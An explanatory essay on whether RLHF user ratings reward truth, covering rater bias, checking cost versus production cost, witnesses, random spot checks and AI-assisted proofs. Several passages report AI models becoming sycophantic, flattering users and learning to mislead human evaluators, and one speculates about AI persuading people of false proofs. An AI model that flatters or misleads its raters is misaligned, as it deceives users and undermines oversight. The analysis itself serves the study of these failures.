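# When checking an AI answer is cheaper than producing it, and when user ratings therefore reward truth

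## How user ratings steer an AI system, and what checking has to do with it

Companies that run AI chatbots collect user ratings and train later versions partly on those ratings. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a second model imitating those people, rate highly. If users mark down false answers, this training makes false answers rarer. But users can mark an answer down for being false only after finding out that it is, which can take anywhere from a few seconds to several years.

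### From a thumbs-up to a changed model

Ordinary user feedback means ratings, votes and visible reactions from people who use an AI system for their own purposes. ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and Meta's assistant lets users attach a heart to a message. On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two models and votes for the better one. Developers also treat behaviour as a kind of rating. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe building social chat characters for Instagram and WhatsApp and recording whether a user wrote again within ten minutes. Developers also pay trained annotators to judge answers, and they often combine these judgements with user feedback. Nie and colleagues relied mainly on annotators and used the users' signals as a supplement, because the user data stayed noisy even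 after heavy filtering.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, divide RLHF into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on prompts paired with good responses. Next they ask people to compare the model's outputs and use the comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that gives each response a single score. Finally they train the language model to produce responses with higher scores, with a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point.

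A simple rule, the Bradley–Terry model, connects votes to scores. If response A has the score r(A) and response B has the score r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being picked. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the votes as closely as possible. The formula has no term for truth, so a response gets a high score because people picked it, for whatever reason.

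A heart or a thumbs-up rates one answer without comparing it to another, so developers train the reward model to predict the reaction itself. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this with Meta's assistant. Users put a heart on roughly one message in a thousand. The team assembled a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a model to estimate the probability that a response would receive one. They then trained a chatbot on that estimate together with two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, built from annotators' judgements. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version trained with no weight on hearts.

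Ratings also influence which finished version of a system a company releases. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that before a release it gives a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. In April 2025 it released a GPT-4o update that had done well in such a test, although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. The update had also added thumbs data as a new reward signal. Three days later OpenAI began to withdraw it because the model had begun flattering users and urging them into impulsive actions.

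### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

People misread answers, press the wrong button and differ in taste. For training, it matters most whether their mistakes consistently favor one kind of answer. Suppose ten thousand people compare a true answer with a false one, and each has a one-in-five chance of voting for the false one by accident. The true answer gets about 80% of the votes, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, so it still wins easily despite the accidental votes. Suppose instead that the false answer sounds more confident, and six voters in ten choose it for that reason while the rest vote for the true one. The true answer then gets about 40% and loses. Collecting ten thousand votes instead of a hundred makes this wrong result more certain.

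Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk state the general rule. Errors that are independent across raters, and centred on a stable preference, fade as labels accumulate. A persistent shift in one direction survives aggregation. (The particular shift that interests them, from stress among paid annotators, is so far a hypothesis.)

Hardly any two users rate the same answer, so their votes on it can't be averaged directly. The reward model does the averaging instead, by fitting one scoring rule to a very large number of loosely similar cases. Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy a reward model loses without paired ratings. They took a public set of paired comparisons and discarded one response from each pair, leaving single responses marked good or bad, like thumbs ratings. A reward model trained on these was only 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on the pairs, and the gap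 narrowed as the data grew. Random error in sparse, unpaired ratings therefore looks manageable, but any systematic bias in the original comparisons would have remained in both datasets.

A direct way to look for such a leaning is to remove the least consistent raters and see whether the average ratings move. If their errors were random, the averages would stay roughly the same. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, analysed two RLHF datasets and found that removing these raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. Those were judgements about harm, where people also disagree about values. The leanings that affect ratings of factual answers are more mundane. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warns that raters favour long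 answers, certain formatting and agreement with what the user already believes, and that these biases pass easily into the final model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for fluent wrong answers among the common sources of error.

Training then amplifies this bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses an idealised formula for the result of the last stage of RLHF, in which a response's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is its score and β is the strength of the training. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and one scores a point higher only because raters like confident wording. Training raises that answer's share from 50% to 73% at β = 1, and to 95% at β = 3. Real training only approximates the formula, but the hearts experiment shows the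 same tendency on a small scale. Users often put a heart on a friendly farewell, and messages containing "bye" were about twice as likely as the average message to receive one. In the version with the most weight on hearts, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye when the user wasn't leaving.

### What it means for a rating to track truth

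The same arithmetic pushes a model towards truth if ratings lean that way. A rating tracks truth when, on average, a true answer gets a higher rating than a false one that looks equally good. The two must look equally good because true answers might be rated higher merely for being better written. Training would then improve the writing, and a false answer in the same polished style would score just as well. Individual users can be wrong quite often, so long as true answers still get higher ratings on average.

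Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user voices a mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the responses that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average. The team then had a model write several candidate responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. On the prompts where endorsing the mistake had scored higher, drawing more candidates made the kept response more likely to agree with the user's error. On the remaining prompts, drawing more candidates made agreement less likely.

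When two answers look alike, raters will tend to favor the true one only if some of them already knew the fact or checked it. Hearts seem to reflect very little of this knowledge or checking. Users did give hearts to factual answers they believed were correct, but the resulting reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether people rate it as correct, and what score the training process assigns to it. Training optimizes only the score, and in the paper's experiments human approval rose while correctness barely improved.

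### Three costs

Whether checking an answer takes a lot of effort depends on what you compare it with. The production cost of an answer is the time, money and skill needed to produce it, and the checking cost is what is needed, in the same terms, to find out whether it is right. Because either a person or an AI system can produce an answer, there are three costs to keep separate: the AI system's cost of producing the answer, what it would cost the user to produce it, and the user's cost of checking it.

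*GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025), which presents OpenAI's collection of realistic professional tasks, estimates how much time an expert saves by trying a model, reviewing its output and doing the work by hand if the output is inadequate. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reanalyses its numbers for GPT-5, a 2025 model. An expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task unaided and 109 minutes to review a finished output, which the model produced in about 4.5 minutes. OpenAI had announced that frontier models could do these tasks roughly a hundred times faster than experts, which is about right for 404 minutes against 4.5 but excludes review time. With review time included, the speed-up cannot exceed about 3.6 times, even if every output is perfect. When the expert also has to redo failed work, the GDPval estimate for GPT-5 falls to between 1.12 and 1.39 times.

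These figures also show why comparing checking time with the AI system's own production time is misleading. The review takes about 24 times as long as the model took to write the output. If the model were ten times faster, that ratio would rise to about 240, even though the review would take the same time and the total would fall slightly, from 113.5 minutes to about 109.5. A user's alternative to checking an AI system's answer is to do the work, so relative checking cost is the checking cost divided by what it would cost the same person to produce the answer without the AI system. For the GDPval tasks it is about 0.27, if one treats the reviewing expert and the producing expert as interchangeable.

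Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, build the distinction into a formal model of a worker who can do a task, delegate it, or delegate it and check. The worker's cost of doing the task is C_w, the AI system's cost is C_a, and the cost of checking is C_v. A worker who delegates, checks, and redoes the task after every error found should expect to spend

C_a + C_v + (share of answers the check catches as wrong) × C_w

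Huang and colleagues often set C_a to zero, since it is typically tiny beside C_w. If the check also catches every error, a little rearranging shows that delegating takes less effort than doing the task exactly when C_v / C_w is smaller than the AI system's success rate. With a system that is right 65% of the time, their illustrative value, delegation saves effort up to a relative checking cost of 0.65. The AI system's own cost has dropped out of the comparison. (The inequality covers effort only. What an uncaught mistake costs, and how reliable the worker is alone, come on top.)

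Relative checking cost can mislead when the user could never have written the answer. To produce a legal letter in Japanese, for example, such a user would have to pay a professional or study for years, so the ratio looks small even though the user can't check the letter. The ratio also helps people decide whether to delegate a task, but a person about to rate an answer faces a different decision. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of checking with a verification budget, the most that anyone is willing to pay for the check. An expert who has to sign the finished document saves time by spending 109 minutes on checking instead of 404 on producing it, but someone deciding whether to rate an answer may not be willing to spend 109 minutes.

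### The claim

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay on OpenAI's strategy for making AI systems safe, Jan Leike states the general principle that "evaluation is easier than generation." He had in mind researchers who supervise AI systems that do research. Applied to ordinary users, the principle becomes the claim that their ratings are reliable when checking an answer takes little effort compared with producing it. The reasoning is that users will make an easy check, find out which answers are false and rate them accordingly, and that training on those ratings will then steer the system toward true answers.

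Some AI answers take much less time to check than to produce. A user who asks an AI system to fill in a hard sudoku might need half an hour to solve it by hand. Checking the grid means looking for repeated digits in the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, and making sure the printed digits haven't changed. That takes a minute or two, less than a tenth of the time needed to solve it. The user can check the answer immediately and needs to know only the rules.

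Now suppose the user asks for a diet that improves health and the AI replies, "Eat only bison and broccoli". This example, like the sudoku, comes from Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, which uses "asymmetry of verification" to mean that some tasks are much easier to check than to solve. Anyone can make up a diet in seconds, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years. A user who tries it may lose two kilos in the first week and press thumbs-up, long before any lasting effect could show. Waiting would not help much, because one person's health proves little without a comparison group, and most users lack the training to judge a clinical trial.

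Checking a sudoku and checking a diet differ in how much effort the check takes, how long the user must wait for the result, and how much the user must know. The definition of checking cost already includes time and skill, but delay and knowledge need separate treatment because extra effort doesn't overcome them in the same way. A user who works twice as hard this evening still can't find out how the diet turns out in ten years or gain a cardiologist's knowledge. The claim about ratings is only about checking cost.

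## What makes an answer cheap to check

A sudoku takes longer to solve than to check because the solver keeps trying digits that turn out not to fit. Some other answers are easy to check because a small random test exposes most errors, or because somebody did most of the checking before the answer existed.

### Searching and testing

Suppose a user asks an AI system for two whole numbers, both larger than 1, whose product is 10,441. Working by hand, the user would divide by 2, 3, 5 and so on through the primes, and would find a factor on the sixteenth division, by 53. Checking the answer 53 × 197 takes one multiplication. The difference in effort grows as the numbers get larger. Cook, in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, considers the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Anyone with a computer can check a proposed pair of factors in a split second, but finding the pair is practically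 impossible, and the security of the internet depends on that.

The number 53 here is what computer scientists call a witness, something extra delivered with an answer that makes it quick to check. They use witnesses to define NP, a class of yes-or-no questions. A type of question belongs to NP if every case whose answer is "yes" has a witness that can be checked in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For example, "Does 10,441 have a factor between 2 and 100?" belongs to such a type. Questions that can be answered quickly belong to NP too, because the checker can ignore the witness and work out the answer directly. Most computer scientists believe that NP also contains questions with no quick solution, but nobody has proved it, and nobody has proved that factoring is one of them.

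The definition guarantees a witness only for "yes" answers. A claim that something doesn't exist is usually harder to support because, as Cook points out, it's difficult to know whether you have looked hard enough. The same is true of a claim that an answer is the best possible, since it means that nothing better exists. But some of these claims also have witnesses.

Take a bakery that asks an AI system for its most profitable daily plan. The oven holds 10 trays, there is flour for at most 6 trays of bread, and a tray of bread earns €3 while a tray of rolls earns €2. The system recommends 6 trays of bread and 4 of rolls, for a profit of €26. The baker can see at once that the plan fits the oven and the flour, but not that every other plan earns less. The witness for that is a pair of multipliers, 2 for the oven limit and 1 for the flour limit:

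2 × (bread + rolls) ≤ 20
1 × bread ≤ 6
Added together: 3 × bread + 2 × rolls ≤ 26

The left side of the last line is the profit, so no plan can earn more than €26. Problems of this kind, called linear programs, can have thousands of variables, and Cook notes that a phone may be able to verify a solution that took a powerful computer to find. Without the multipliers, the recommendation would be just as good, but the baker would find it much harder to confirm.

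Quick checks also make an unreliable AI system useful, Cook argues, because the user can throw away a wrong answer and ask again. If each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others, the user checks 1/p answers on average to find a right one. If checking a sudoku takes two minutes and the system is right one time in five, the user spends an average of ten minutes checking, compared with thirty minutes solving the puzzle by hand.

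### Random spot checks

Some answers take little work to check even though they arrive without a witness. Suppose a program has multiplied two square matrices (tables of numbers), A and B, and returned a third. The schoolbook method computes each entry of the product AB by multiplying a row of A by a column of B, number by number, and adding the results. For 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, this takes 1,000 multiplications for each of a million entries, or a billion in total. Recomputing the product this way would take another billion.

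The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a test that takes much less computation. To check the returned matrix, C, the checker flips a coin for each of the 1,000 columns and records the results as a list r of ones and zeros. The checker then multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the resulting list, and multiplies C by r. If C is the correct product, A(Br) and Cr are always identical. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes a million multiplications, so one round takes about three million.

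A small example shows how the check can miss an error. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the program returned 51 instead of 50. If the coins give r = (1, 1), then A(Br) = (41, 93) and Cr = (41, 94), so the check catches the error. If they give r = (1, 0), both sides equal (19, 43) and the check misses the error, because the column containing the wrong entry is multiplied by zero.

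A round misses an error at most half the time, whatever the error is. If every coin is fixed except the one for a wrong entry's column, changing that coin from 0 to 1 changes the difference between A(Br) and Cr, in the wrong entry's row, by exactly the size of the error. The difference therefore can't be zero for both values of the coin, so at least one of them produces a mismatch. Each new round uses fresh coins, so twenty rounds miss an error with a probability of at most 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. They take 60 million multiplications, 6% of the original billion. For n by n matrices the ratio is 60/n, so checking saves nothing when n is 60 or less, and saves a larger share of the work as n grows beyond that.

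Recomputing randomly chosen entries is a far worse check than Freivalds' test. Three million multiplications are enough to recompute 3,000 of the million entries, which gives a 0.3% chance of finding a single wrong one. Freivalds' test does better because each comparison combines a whole row into one number, so an error anywhere in the row can show up. The claims in most chatbot answers can't be combined like this. A user who looks up one randomly chosen claim out of twenty has a 5% chance of catching a single false one, and no single lookup can check all twenty.

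The coins also have to stay secret until the answer is final. In the small example, if the second coin were zero and the program had that value in advance, it could put any numbers in the second column without affecting the result of the check.

### How general the asymmetry is

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* sorts tasks by how hard they are to check compared with how hard they are to solve. Besides sudoku, his easily checked examples include crosswords and BrowseComp, a set of questions that may require browsing hundreds of websites. A few direct searches show whether a proposed answer to a BrowseComp question meets its conditions. Wei also says that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but any layperson can quickly tell whether it works properly. That example is weaker than the others, because a layperson would notice a broken upload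 button but not a flaw that exposes private messages.

Some tasks take about as much work to check as to do. Wei's examples are adding two 900-digit numbers and following someone else's data-processing code. Addition takes one pass through the digits, and a reliable check has to read all the digits too. Freivalds' test is also close to this minimum, since one round does about one multiplication for each number in the three matrices, but ordinary matrix multiplication takes so much more work that a large gap remains. Wei's hard cases, where checking takes more work than proposing an answer, include the bison-and-broccoli diet and fact-checking an essay.

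Jan Leike made a broader claim in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), a talk to other researchers. He said that evaluation is easier than generation across many domains. Spectators can tell who is winning a match that they couldn't play in, and shoppers can choose a smartphone that they couldn't build. His most useful example for AI systems is a bug in a large program. If somebody points to a line of code and gives an input that makes it fail, a reviewer can confirm the bug far more easily than find it. The line and the input are a witness that the program has a bug, but they don't show whether it has others. Leike accepted that a reviewer who confirms every reported bug may still miss some. He also allowed exceptions. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than judging whether a scribble is your signature. An audience member replied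 that digital signatures work the other way round, because everyone can verify them but they are very hard to produce without the secret key.

Much of the distance between Wei and Leike comes from what each counts as producing an answer. Wei counts the cost of proposing any answer, so a diet costs a few seconds. Leike compares evaluation with doing the task well. Somebody who wanted to produce a diet that was known to work would have to run the trial that a checker would run, and the costs would be about equal. Both comparisons are legitimate, but an AI system can produce a plausible diet at Wei's price. Leike himself didn't expect the principle to rescue ratings indefinitely. He pointed out that AI systems take on harder tasks as they improve while people's ability to evaluate doesn't keep pace, and he expected RLHF to begin failing at the point where people can no longer evaluate the work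 reliably. (His proposed remedy was to have AI assistants help with the evaluation.)

### Checks prepared in advance

Checking an answer to a competition mathematics problem can take as long as solving it, unless you have the answer key. Wei describes preparing a key as front-loading the work, because somebody solves the problem once and anyone can then check any number of answers against it. Programming sites such as Leetcode do the same with test suites, which are collections of inputs with known correct outputs. Preparation doesn't always make checking trivial. A list of famous Dutch players would help with "Name a Dutch soccer player", but an obscure name would still take some work to check.

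Preparing a check is worthwhile when it can be used on many answers. If a test suite takes five hours to write and a developer uses it on 1,000 programs, the preparation takes 18 seconds per program, compared with five hours if the suite tests only one. Companies training an AI system can usually spread out the preparation this way, because they can test thousands of attempts at the same problem. A person asking about their own lease or rash can't, because the check would serve only their question, and nobody has already written an answer key for it.

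The payoff in training is the subject of Wei's "verifier's law", which holds that how easily an AI system can learn a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He gives five conditions for a task that is easy to train on:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- The result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
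- The check can rank several solutions to one problem, instead of only sorting them into right and wrong.

Wei's example of a task that meets all five is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 unit hexagons. Google's AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly proposes candidates and scores them, has worked on this problem. A program can check whether the small hexagons overlap and rank the candidates by the size of the outer one. Where a check can only return "right" or "wrong", Wei suggests averaging the results over many examples.

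Wei supports the law by observing that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI systems have so far solved most of them. This evidence is weak because, as he also observes, benchmarks that are hard to check struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. He proposes a more convincing mechanism, in which fast, accurate checks let a training process make many small corrections, each based on good information.

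Ordinary user feedback on factual questions meets most of these conditions. The facts are settled, a thumbs-up takes a second, millions of users can give one at the same time, and averaging turns their reactions into a graded score. It fails the fourth condition whenever users react without checking. A user who spends two minutes checking a sudoku is too slow for Wei's second condition, but their rating is excellent evidence. Wei was describing checks that a machine runs repeatedly, so his list is little help in predicting whether a person will bother to check.

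### How prepared checks fail

A check prepared in advance is reliable only if it was prepared well. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which AI systems fix real bugs in open-source software and prepared tests decide whether each fix works. Software developers had already screened its 500 problems for quality. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of them that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. For example, a test might demand a particular function name that the bug report never mentioned. The audited problems were the most likely to have bad tests, so the rate doesn't apply to the rest. But even if all the other tests were perfect, the tests for about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, would still reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, so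 passing a test didn't always show that a model could fix the bug.

Tests can also pass wrong work. A program that sorts a list of prices but wrongly deletes duplicates will pass every test in which all the prices differ. Failing a sound test proves that a program is wrong, but passing a hundred tests doesn't prove that it's right. The share of wrong answers that an evaluator accepts is its false positive rate. When most answers are wrong, even a modest rate can make a large share of the accepted answers wrong. If an AI system writes 20 right programs and 80 wrong ones, and the tests accept all of the right ones and a tenth of the wrong ones, then 8 of the 28 accepted programs are wrong.

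Formal proof checkers come closest to removing this problem. Programs such as Lean and Isabelle accept a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules, so a person no longer needs to read the steps. Somebody still has to make sure that the formal statement is the one they wanted to prove. For example, Paul Erdős's unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. If a formal version numbers the points from 1 to n but forgets to require that they be different, you could put half of them on one spot and half on another spot one unit away. That gives n²/4 pairs, far more than distinct points allow. Lean would correctly accept a proof of this result, but the result would have no bearing on Erdős's question.

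### Two mathematical results from 2026

In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, and credited Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to it. Human Progress' *AI helps disprove 87-year-old mathematical conjecture* quotes a press report that the counterexample is 216 characters long. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches volumes near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map can be undone in a small region around any point. The conjecture was that the map can then be undone everywhere at once, so that no two inputs give the same output.

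One map is enough to refute it. Alpöge's takes (x, y, z) to the three numbers

(1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy)
y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy)
2x − 3x²y − x³z

For the input (0, 0, −1/4), every term containing x or y vanishes and the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). For the input (1, −3/2, 13/2), the product xy is −3/2, so 1+xy and 4+3xy are both −1/2. The first output number is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The two inputs give the same output, and checking this takes only arithmetic with fractions.

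The remaining step is to show that the determinant is the same nonzero number, −2, at every point. That takes some calculus and a long expansion in which everything except the −2 cancels, which a computer algebra program can do. A relative of Freivalds' test also works. The determinant is a polynomial of degree at most 18, so if it weren't always −2, evaluating it once, with x, y and z drawn at random from a million whole numbers, would still give −2 with a probability of at most 18 in a million.

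In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, Terence Tao explains why blind search would probably never have found the map. For the determinant to be constant, 1,299 coefficients must all vanish, while a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. By contrast, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the map in Isabelle on the day it was announced. To guard against proving the wrong statement, they also proved that the formulas they had entered as derivatives are the map's derivatives. Their result covers three or more dimensions, and the two-dimensional case is still open.

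Two months earlier, OpenAI (2026) had announced that one of its internal models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Erdős believed that the number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart grows barely faster than the number of points. The model proved that, for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many n, n points can be arranged to form at least n^(1+δ) such pairs. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, has since shown that δ can be 0.014. At that rate, doubling the points multiplies the pairs by about 2.02.

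Nobody could refute this conjecture with a single picture, because it concerns what happens as n grows without limit, and even a huge arrangement with surprisingly many unit distances would be consistent with it. The checker has to follow an argument that covers infinitely many arrangements and relies on algebraic number theory, a field most geometers don't work in. Hindustan Times' *We taught machines to generate answers* puts the model's output at about 125 pages. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* mentions hundreds of pages of logic and calculations, which outside experts saw only in edited form. Both figures describe the model's output, which may be much longer than the proof.

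OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the proof, and nine of them wrote a companion paper. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified and complete proof in about four pages. The check was not especially slow for people with the right training. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI approached because he knew the number theory involved, wrote that it didn't take him long to convince himself that the proof was correct. Victor Wang found the process relatively smooth, and thought this was because the argument fits in a few pages for a reader with a graduate course or two in the subject. He suspected that people would have been less willing to check the details of a longer argument. But the short version exists partly because experts had already condensed the model's proof. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, wrote that he lacked the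 background to assess the proof in detail.

The effort of checking relative to finding the counterexample is harder to estimate. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believes the same experts would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent studying the model's. If so, checking took roughly as much effort as finding one would have, at least for this group. One reason to doubt this is that her colleague Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to build a counterexample and failed, and he warns that people are always tempted to call a finished proof obvious. Wood's estimate also assumes that the group already knew to look for a counterexample, when most experts believed the conjecture.

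Proof checkers have since replaced much of the reading. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version of the proof in 14,831 lines of Lean. This version assumes two older theorems without proving them, and the team compared both statements by hand with the published originals. A separate formalization of about 33,000 lines makes the same two assumptions. A mathematician who trusts Lean can skip the proof in either version, but still has to read the main statement and the two assumptions and know enough to judge whether they are right.

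Both results turned out to be correct, so they are a favorably biased sample. Wood points out that the unit distance success leaves out the times an AI system claimed a proof and was wrong. Putting in the numbers would quickly expose a false counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. But a false proof of the unit distance result could contain one bad step among many good ones, and an expert might have to work through most of the proof to find it. Wood expects that it will often be easier for an AI system to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one, and she doesn't think mathematicians are ready for that.

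## Where checking costs more than producing

In some common situations, checking an answer takes more work than producing it, because only the producer chooses what goes into it. A mathematician can build a proof from methods they know well, but a reader looking for a bad step has to follow every method in the proof.

### Claims that something is absent

If a website lets visitors post comments, a visitor may be able to slip in code that runs in other readers' browsers and steals their logins. The programmer can prevent this with about one line of code that makes browsers display every angle bracket as an ordinary character instead of treating it as the start of a command. Visitors can then no longer use bold type or pictures in their comments, but the design is so simple that it leaves little room for a security hole.

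Now suppose the programmer asks an AI system for a filter that allows bold type and pictures but blocks anything dangerous. The system returns 2,000 lines of code with an assurance that they contain no security hole. To confirm this, the programmer has to consider every kind of formatting command, every misspelling that some browser tolerates, and every combination of these. If the filter misses even one dangerous case, the assurance is false.

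Testing can't cover every case either. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and a computer that tested a billion of them a second would need about 585 years to test them all. A formal proof can cover all the inputs, but somebody first has to define "secure" precisely.

A search that finds almost nothing is also weak evidence that there is little to find. Daniel Stenberg founded curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet, almost thirty years ago, and the project estimates that it has thirty billion installations. People often describe its code as some of the most scrutinized in the world. In his blog post *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg mentions that Anthropic's model Mythos found only one low-severity problem in its first scan. Yet halfway through the release cycle, the project had already confirmed twelve vulnerabilities for its next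 release, a record. All the vulnerabilities from the previous few years were of low or medium severity, so the code may well deserve its reputation, but it had far more flaws than the first scan suggested.

### Answers with many separate claims

Suppose an AI system takes 20 seconds to write an essay on the history of coffee that contains 40 factual claims. If a reader needs three minutes to look up each claim, checking them all takes two hours, 360 times as long as writing the essay.

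In 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini said that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it, a claim now called Brandolini's law. He meant it wryly and had no measurements, but it is easy to see why checking can take longer. Writing "Coffee reached Venice in 1570" takes a few seconds whether or not the date is right. Checking the date means finding a source and deciding whether to trust it.

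The difference between checking time and producing time is smaller for someone who would otherwise write the essay. Suppose typing it takes 40 minutes and looking up its 40 facts takes 120. A careful writer who does both spends 160 minutes, so checking takes 0.75 times as long as producing. A writer who relies on memory spends only 40 minutes, so checking takes three times as long. The careful writer has already checked the facts, but if an AI system produces the essay without consulting any sources, the reader has to do all the checking.

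Checking only part of the essay saves time but often misses errors. If two of the 40 claims are false, looking up five at random takes 15 minutes and catches at least one of them about 24% of the time. To have a 90% chance of catching at least one, the reader has to look up 27 claims, which takes 81 minutes. Long answers are also likely to contain an error. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 40 are right is 13%.

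### Answers without their witness

Suppose you ask an AI system for a number that is the product of exactly two primes. It can pick 101 and 103, multiply them and send you 10,403. If it sends only the product, you have to search for a factor, and if you try the primes in order, the first one that divides it is the twenty-sixth. If it also sends the two factors, you can confirm the product with one multiplication and confirm that both factors are prime by dividing each by 2, 3, 5 and 7. If the primes have 1,000 digits each, the search is hopeless, but multiplying them is still easy.

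The factors are a witness, which the producer already had and could have included with almost no extra work. Many chatbot answers leave out something similar. If an AI system reads a rainfall figure from a table and gives you only the figure, you have to find the table again to check it. With a link to the right row, you could check it at a glance.

Even a text that includes its evidence may not show how the evidence fits together. Ma (2026) makes this complaint about scientific papers in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification*. A researcher has in mind a network of claims, evidence and assumptions, but a paper presents them in an order that suits a reader and leaves out many of the links between them. Every reviewer and reader then has to reconstruct those links before judging whether the evidence supports the claims. The author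 could instead record them once. If that took the author ten hours and saved each of 30 readers one hour, the field would save 20 hours overall.

Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a file that links each claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that a reviewer can check one part without reading everything. A prototype exists, but Ma hasn't yet tested whether it saves reviewers time, and concedes that someone could generate a plausible but worthless blueprint as easily as a plausible paper.

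### The dispute over Wentworth's post

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post by AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, disputes the belief that checking an answer is generally easier than producing one. Wentworth traces the belief to the theory of NP. But NP by definition includes only problems whose answers are easy to check, so it isn't evidence that checking is easy for other problems.

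His counterexample is about programs that halt, or eventually stop running. Writing one is easy, since a program that prints "hello" and ends is enough. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide for every program whether it halts. For example, a program could go through the even numbers above 2 and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. It would halt only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have been trying to settle that conjecture since 1742.

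Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, replied that most people get the intuition that checking is easier than producing from everyday experience. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and people often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. He also thought that the halting example relied on borderline cases. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and get one of 6.000001 inches, you don't need a precise instrument to measure it, because you can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, you can send back the Goldbach program and ask for one that obviously halts.

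Wentworth answered that checking becomes hard when the checker has to be right about every possible input, particularly if there is an adversary. An adversary will look for a program that seems obviously fine but isn't, and the checker won't know to send it back. He also disputed the everyday examples, arguing that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. He argued that if missing a problem carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review.

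Christiano replied that under that rule nobody would feel competent to write papers either, and that delegating work to AI systems requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. He accepted that finding a hole in a program is hard, because an attacker can hide it in one place while the defender has to search everywhere. But, like Leike, he thought that a hole is usually easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out, and that an AI system could point it out. He asked for an example of a security hole that is still hard to confirm after it has been pointed out.

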